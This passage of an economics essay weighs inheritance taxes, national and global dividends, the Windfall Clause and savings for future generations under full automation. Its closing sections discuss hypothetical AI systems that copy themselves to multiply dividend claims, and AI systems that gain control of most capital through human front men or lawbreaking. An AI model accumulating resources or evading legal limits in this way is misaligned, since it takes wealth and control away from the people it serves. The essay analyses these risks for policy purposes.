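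| Desert | Little, but no blame for not working | Little, since Mara did most of the saving that hurt |
| Reciprocity | The same as anyone else | The same as anyone else |
| Common inheritance | An equal share of nature and inherited knowledge | What her family added |
| Private title | At least what he could get if nobody owned the land | Nearly everything |
| Equality of resources | An equal start, with insurance | Whatever a steep inheritance tax leaves |
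| Sufficiency | Enough for a good life | Everything, once Leo has enough |
| Equal standing | A secure income and an equal say | Whatever gives her no power over others |

None of these grounds requires Leo to work when there is no work to do, and all except desert give him some positive claim. The claim ranges from a forager's living to an equal share of nearly everything. Supporters of common inheritance, equal resources and equal standing could agree on a generous dividend and a heavy tax on large inheritances, though for different reasons.

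In *Limiting lifetime inheritances and gifts*, Robeyns (2025) proposes a 100 percent tax on anything a person inherits or is given above a lifetime limit. With a limit of $2 million, Nadia would have 11 times Leo's wealth instead of 1,100 times. Trammell and Patel also single out large inheritances, partly because taxing them should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital would. By one estimate they cite, about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned.

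Rawls would allow inherited fortunes if they benefited the people with the least and did not undermine political equality or fair opportunity. Under full automation, a rich family's savings would no longer raise wages, so they would help Leo mainly through taxes or public dividends. A 2 percent yearly tax on Nadia's $220 million would raise $4.4 million, enough to pay 110 people $40,000 each. If a limit on inheritance made families like hers save much less, Leo might do better with the yearly tax. The choice then depends partly on how strongly people are motivated to save for their grandchildren, which is an empirical question.

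The grounds also lead to different conclusions about Tom if he can sell his stake. Suppose he sells it at 25, spends the money and has nothing at 60. Nozick would leave him to charity. Under Dworkin's principle, Tom has little to complain about because he took a risk he could have avoided, but a grandchild who had no say would be protected. Frankfurt and Anderson would help both of them. Anderson criticised theories that would let a hospital turn away an injured driver because he had carelessly failed to buy insurance. On her view, a society of equals should not let people lose their standing through one bad decision, which is another reason to make the stakes unsellable.

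## Do foreigners, future people and AI systems have a claim?

The size of an equal share depends on how many people are counted. Suppose the public fund that pays Leo $40,000 a year belongs to the United States and pays the same to each of its 340 million residents, for a total of $13.6 trillion. Split among the world's 8 billion people, that would come to $1,700 each. An American would lose 96 percent of the dividend, while someone living on $2 a day would more than triple their income.

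The arguments for a share without work don't settle who should get one. Paine thought the earth was originally everyone's, and people in many countries wrote the text that AI systems learned from, so foreigners may have a claim. People born a century from now will have done as little to create that inheritance as Leo has. If an AI system had interests, a government would need a reason to exclude it.

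### Why poor countries may stop catching up

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Their workers had little equipment, so importing machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up growth, because a country would gain little from having available workers. As a rough rule, each country's income per person would then stay in proportion to the capital it started with.

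Suppose one country has $300,000 of capital per person and another has $30,000, and machines return 20 percent a year in both, giving incomes of $60,000 and $6,000 per person. If each country reinvests half its income, both grow by 10 percent a year. The poorer country reaches $60,000 per person after about 24 years, but the richer one is still ten times as rich. Natural resources earn too little to close much of the gap, even if the poorest countries owned all of them. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

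Poor countries could lose out well before automation is complete, according to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. In their model, a poor country exports goods that take a lot of labour to make, and rich countries combine these with capital. Competition sets the pay for each unit of labour at

pay = (1 − α) × (K/L)^α

where K/L is the world's capital per worker and α is the capital share. An invention that lets machines take over some tasks raises α. If K/L is 2 and α rises from 0.3 to 0.5, world output grows by 15 percent but pay falls by 18 percent, and so does the income of a country that lives on these exports. If K/L is 20, the same invention raises pay by 30 percent, because the gain in output outweighs labour's smaller share.

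When the winners and losers live in one country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for doing this between countries. In the long run, people may respond to higher returns by building more capital, which can raise pay again. But if machines can fully replace workers and natural resources are scarce, all the long-run gains go to the owners of the resources.

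Poor countries could also lose their most successful economic strategy, which is to export cheap manufactured goods and gradually learn to make more complex ones. South Korea did this instead of following advice to concentrate on growing rice. If robots can make the cheap goods, rich countries have less reason to buy them from abroad.

Such forecasts can fail badly. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted in 1969 that Asia would never develop. They also accept that some inventions may make workers more useful, as microscopes did. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a hopeful future where people can get expert advice wherever they live, though it treats a more intense form of today's inequality as the most plausible outcome. Free advice could improve villagers' health, but they would still need something to sell or a share of somebody's capital.

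### Should dividends stop at the border?

A national dividend is much easier to start than a global one, because national governments already collect taxes and pay benefits and there is no world government to do so. Voters are also more likely to support it. But people don't choose where they are born, so anyone who objects to Nadia's fortune because she did nothing to earn it will struggle to explain why an American baby should get $40,000 a year and a baby in Malawi should get nothing.

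A country could share part of its dividend. If the American fund set aside 10 percent for the whole world, each person on earth would get $170 a year, and each American would still get about $36,000 on top of that.

Without such sharing, migration becomes a harder problem. Immigrants today usually add to output by working, but under full automation they would mainly add claims on it. Admitting 10 million people to the American scheme would cost each existing resident about $1,140 a year, while each newcomer would gain $38,900. This would give people abroad more reason to come and residents more reason to keep them out. A waiting period before newcomers could receive payments would ease the conflict, but it would leave some residents with no income.

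Countries may need to cooperate on taxes even if each pays only its own citizens. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts every new one in the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 20 percent, this takes just over two years. Factories that don't need workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

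Large countries can pressure today's tax havens because the havens' economies are small. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that hid Americans' accounts. But if machines drive growth, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries would then be unable to pressure it.

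Countries whose machines belong to foreigners would find it hardest to pay a dividend. If machines produce $10,000 per resident and foreigners own 80 percent of them, a 40 percent tax that reaches only local owners would pay each resident $800 instead of $4,000. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes a similar drain on the tax base. In its simulations, deeper automation also makes wealth concentrate faster, which leaves less time to act while acting is still easy.

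### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could promise to share their profits with the world before governments reach any agreement. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract under which a company would give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of the world's annual economic output.

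| Company's profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion (0.1 percent of world output), 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

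Companies might agree because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. An earlier paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), supposes that a company has a 1 percent chance of earning such profits from 2060 onward. With future costs discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A company that already expected the windfall would have much less reason to sign.

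The main advantage over a tax is that the money can cross borders. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide it among countries or among people. If it were split equally among about 195 countries, each country's share would be worth roughly $250,000 to each of Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people and less than $2 to each Indian. Splitting it equally among 10 billion people would give each person $49.

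Even $49 a year depends on one company earning most of the profits. If 100 companies each earned 0.9 percent of world output, together they would earn 90 percent of it but give away less than 1 percent of their profits. The schedule therefore guards against one dominant company much better than against a high capital share.

A company might try to avoid its contract to share profits by moving them to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the contract cover subsidiaries and count the sale price as profit. They are less sure that courts could enforce it against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed. A company could reduce that problem by pledging shares instead of cash and giving new investors first claim on the windfall.

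The essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises a different objection, that managers would end up controlling the money. A founder who owns a tenth of a company would normally have a tenth of its profits to spend. If the company pledges half its profits, the founder's share falls to a twentieth, but the founder may get to choose which causes receive the pledged half. That would make it more tempting to win the race to build powerful AI, and more alarming to lose it to a rival with different politics.

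*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a model that suggests the opposite. When every company has pledged part of the winnings, they compete for a smaller prize. But the prize shrinks only if companies value donated money less than money they keep, and according to the essay, their managers may not. Both concerns are reasons to name the recipients in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch separate trusts to distribute the money, though a company might still influence who ran them.

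According to the essay, written in about 2023, no company was known to have signed such a clause and set up a binding trust. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped its profit caps when it reorganised in 2025. The 5 percent share donations Altman suggested in 2026 would benefit only one country.

### How much should people leave for the unborn?

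If the fund pays out its whole 20 percent return, everyone gets $40,000 a year and the fund never grows. If it pays out three quarters and reinvests the rest, the dividend starts at $30,000 and grows by 5 percent a year. It passes $40,000 after six years and reaches about $130,000 after thirty. Reinvesting therefore leaves people who die within six years with less than a full payout would, but it benefits nearly everyone born later.

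A formula that Korinek and Stiglitz use to describe long-run interest rates can be rearranged to show how much a planner would reinvest:

growth = (return − discount) / η

The discount is how much less the planner values spending for each year it is delayed. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. The table assumes a 20 percent return and a constant population.

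| Discount | η | Return reinvested | Dividend now | Dividend in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 40% | $24,000 | $242,000 |
| None | 2 | 50% | $20,000 | $349,000 |
| 4% | 1 | 80% | $8,000 | $687,000 |
| None | 1 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, the planner counts future people equally and decides every year that it is worth waiting another year, so nobody ever receives anything. A government can avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum dividend or by giving much more weight to poorer generations. If the fund grows at all, future people will be far richer, so the second approach favours earlier generations without counting anyone less for being born later.

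In practice people alive today will decide how much to leave for future people, and they have reasons to spend too much. Trammell and Patel suggest that a society without other redistribution might need to limit how fast people can spend their own capital, to keep them from leaving their descendants with nothing.

Without wages, a young person with no dividend would depend on gifts until their parents died. If people had children at 30 and lived to 110, their children would be 80 when they inherited. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for everyone.

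### Do larger families get a larger share?

Trammell and Patel suggest that if governments permanently capped inequality, the families with the most children could come to dominate, rather than those that save the most. Today, each extra child reduces the inheritance and education money available to the others. Paying everyone an equal dividend would remove much of that cost.

Suppose a group starts as 1 percent of the population and grows by 2 percent a year, while everyone else's numbers stay the same. This growth rate requires about three and a half surviving children per woman if generations are 28 years apart. After a century the group is 7.2 times as large and receives about 6.8 percent of a dividend shared equally among everyone. It receives 35 percent after two centuries and half after about 232 years.

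A government could respond in several ways. The table shows what happens to a $40,000 dividend after a century if the total payout stays fixed.

| Rule | What people receive | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per head | About $37,600 each | Everyone, including people with no children |
| Fixed share per family line | About $5,500 each in the growing group, $40,000 for the rest | Children in large families |
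| Share at birth only | An amount that depends on the year of birth | People born in years with many births |

Under the last rule, the stakes of people who die go to babies born that year. If 100 people die and 125 are born, each baby gets a stake that pays $32,000 a year, while older people keep their $40,000. After someone is born, their stake doesn't shrink if other families have more children. But two sisters born in different years could have different incomes for life.

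Fixed family shares are the hardest to defend, because children with many siblings would receive less as a result of their parents' decisions. They would also recreate inherited inequality, since an only child of only children would collect several people's shares. Equal shares per head would cost little at first, because the fund would have to grow by only about 0.06 percent a year to keep the dividend at $40,000 throughout the first century. Even if the population eventually grew by 2 percent a year, the fund could keep up by reinvesting a tenth of its return.

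Land can't grow as the fund can, so if the population doubles, each person's equal share of the coast halves. A growing group also gains votes, which it could use to change the rules. Still, few groups are likely to keep the same birth rate for two centuries, and some of their children will leave the group.

### What if claimants can copy themselves?

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems that have conscious experiences and interests that matter morally. With enough hardware, such a system could produce millions of adult copies of itself faster than a human couple could have one baby.

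Suppose a country of a million people divides $40 billion a year equally, and the law counts every digital mind as a person. If a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, each one can spend most of its $40,000 on running new copies, which then collect payments of their own. Copying stays profitable until there are 400 million claimants and each receives $100 a year, which is enough to run a digital mind but too little for a person to live on.

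Dividing the money according to how much good it does would leave humans even worse off. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life, before counting that digital minds might think faster or feel more pleasure.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this reasoning confuses one being that has a very strong claim with many beings whose ordinary claims add up. The difference matters to people who think many small benefits shouldn't outweigh one person's survival. However, the equal dividend still runs out even if each copy's claim is no stronger than a person's.

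Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any limit on copying by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably restrict births, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Similar rules for AI systems would not discriminate against them for being made of silicon. A required deposit seems fairer than a fixed share per family line, because it prevents new copies from living in poverty.

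Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and people get 0.01 percent. The digital minds would do almost as well as if they had everything. How well people would do depends on growth. If total output became a million times larger, people would have 100 times today's output. If it became only 1,000 times larger, they would have a tenth of today's output. Before accepting, people would have to know that output would grow more than ten-thousandfold, and trust the digital minds to keep the bargain afterwards. Designing minds that want to keep it could make that more likely, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether consent means much when somebody has engineered it.

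All of this depends on whether AI systems can have interests. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that they are not conscious and do not suffer, Business Standard reported in October 2026. If he is right, an AI system has no claim to a dividend, and copying it adds no claims. But his view is about today's systems, and Shulman and Bostrom are concerned with later ones that could be different. A government that was unsure could restrict the copying of any system that might be conscious before giving such systems a right to payments, because it would be much harder to withdraw that right from a billion claimants.

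### Ownership without interests

Companies and foundations own property without being conscious, and AI systems might likewise come to control capital whether or not they are conscious. Growiec and colleagues list several ways this could happen: the law might recognise AI systems as legal persons, companies might let them make contracts and decisions, or the systems might act through human front men or break the law.

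Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of all capital, and all capital returns 20 percent a year. The AI systems reinvest all their returns, while people reinvest half of theirs. If nobody takes anyone else's property, the AI systems will control half of all capital after about 53 years and more than 98 percent after a century, even though people will also keep getting richer.

Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether a machine's income goes to a foreigner or to an AI system, since neither shares it with them. Inequality among people might fall as AI systems' share of the economy grew, so a government that watched only the gap between rich and poor citizens could miss the larger loss to people as a whole. Land and energy would be the most likely causes of conflict. People could be 100 times richer than today and still be outbid by even richer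 AI systems every time a seafront flat or a power station came up for sale.

Governments could bar AI systems from owning property without deciding whether those systems are conscious. They could require every asset to have an identifiable human or public owner who receives the income, and could tax capital whose owner they couldn't find. But if some AI systems turn out to have interests, the law would leave them dependent on whoever owned the hardware they ran on. A human trustee could hold enough money to keep such a system running without giving it a fortune to reinvest, much as trustees now look after property for children.
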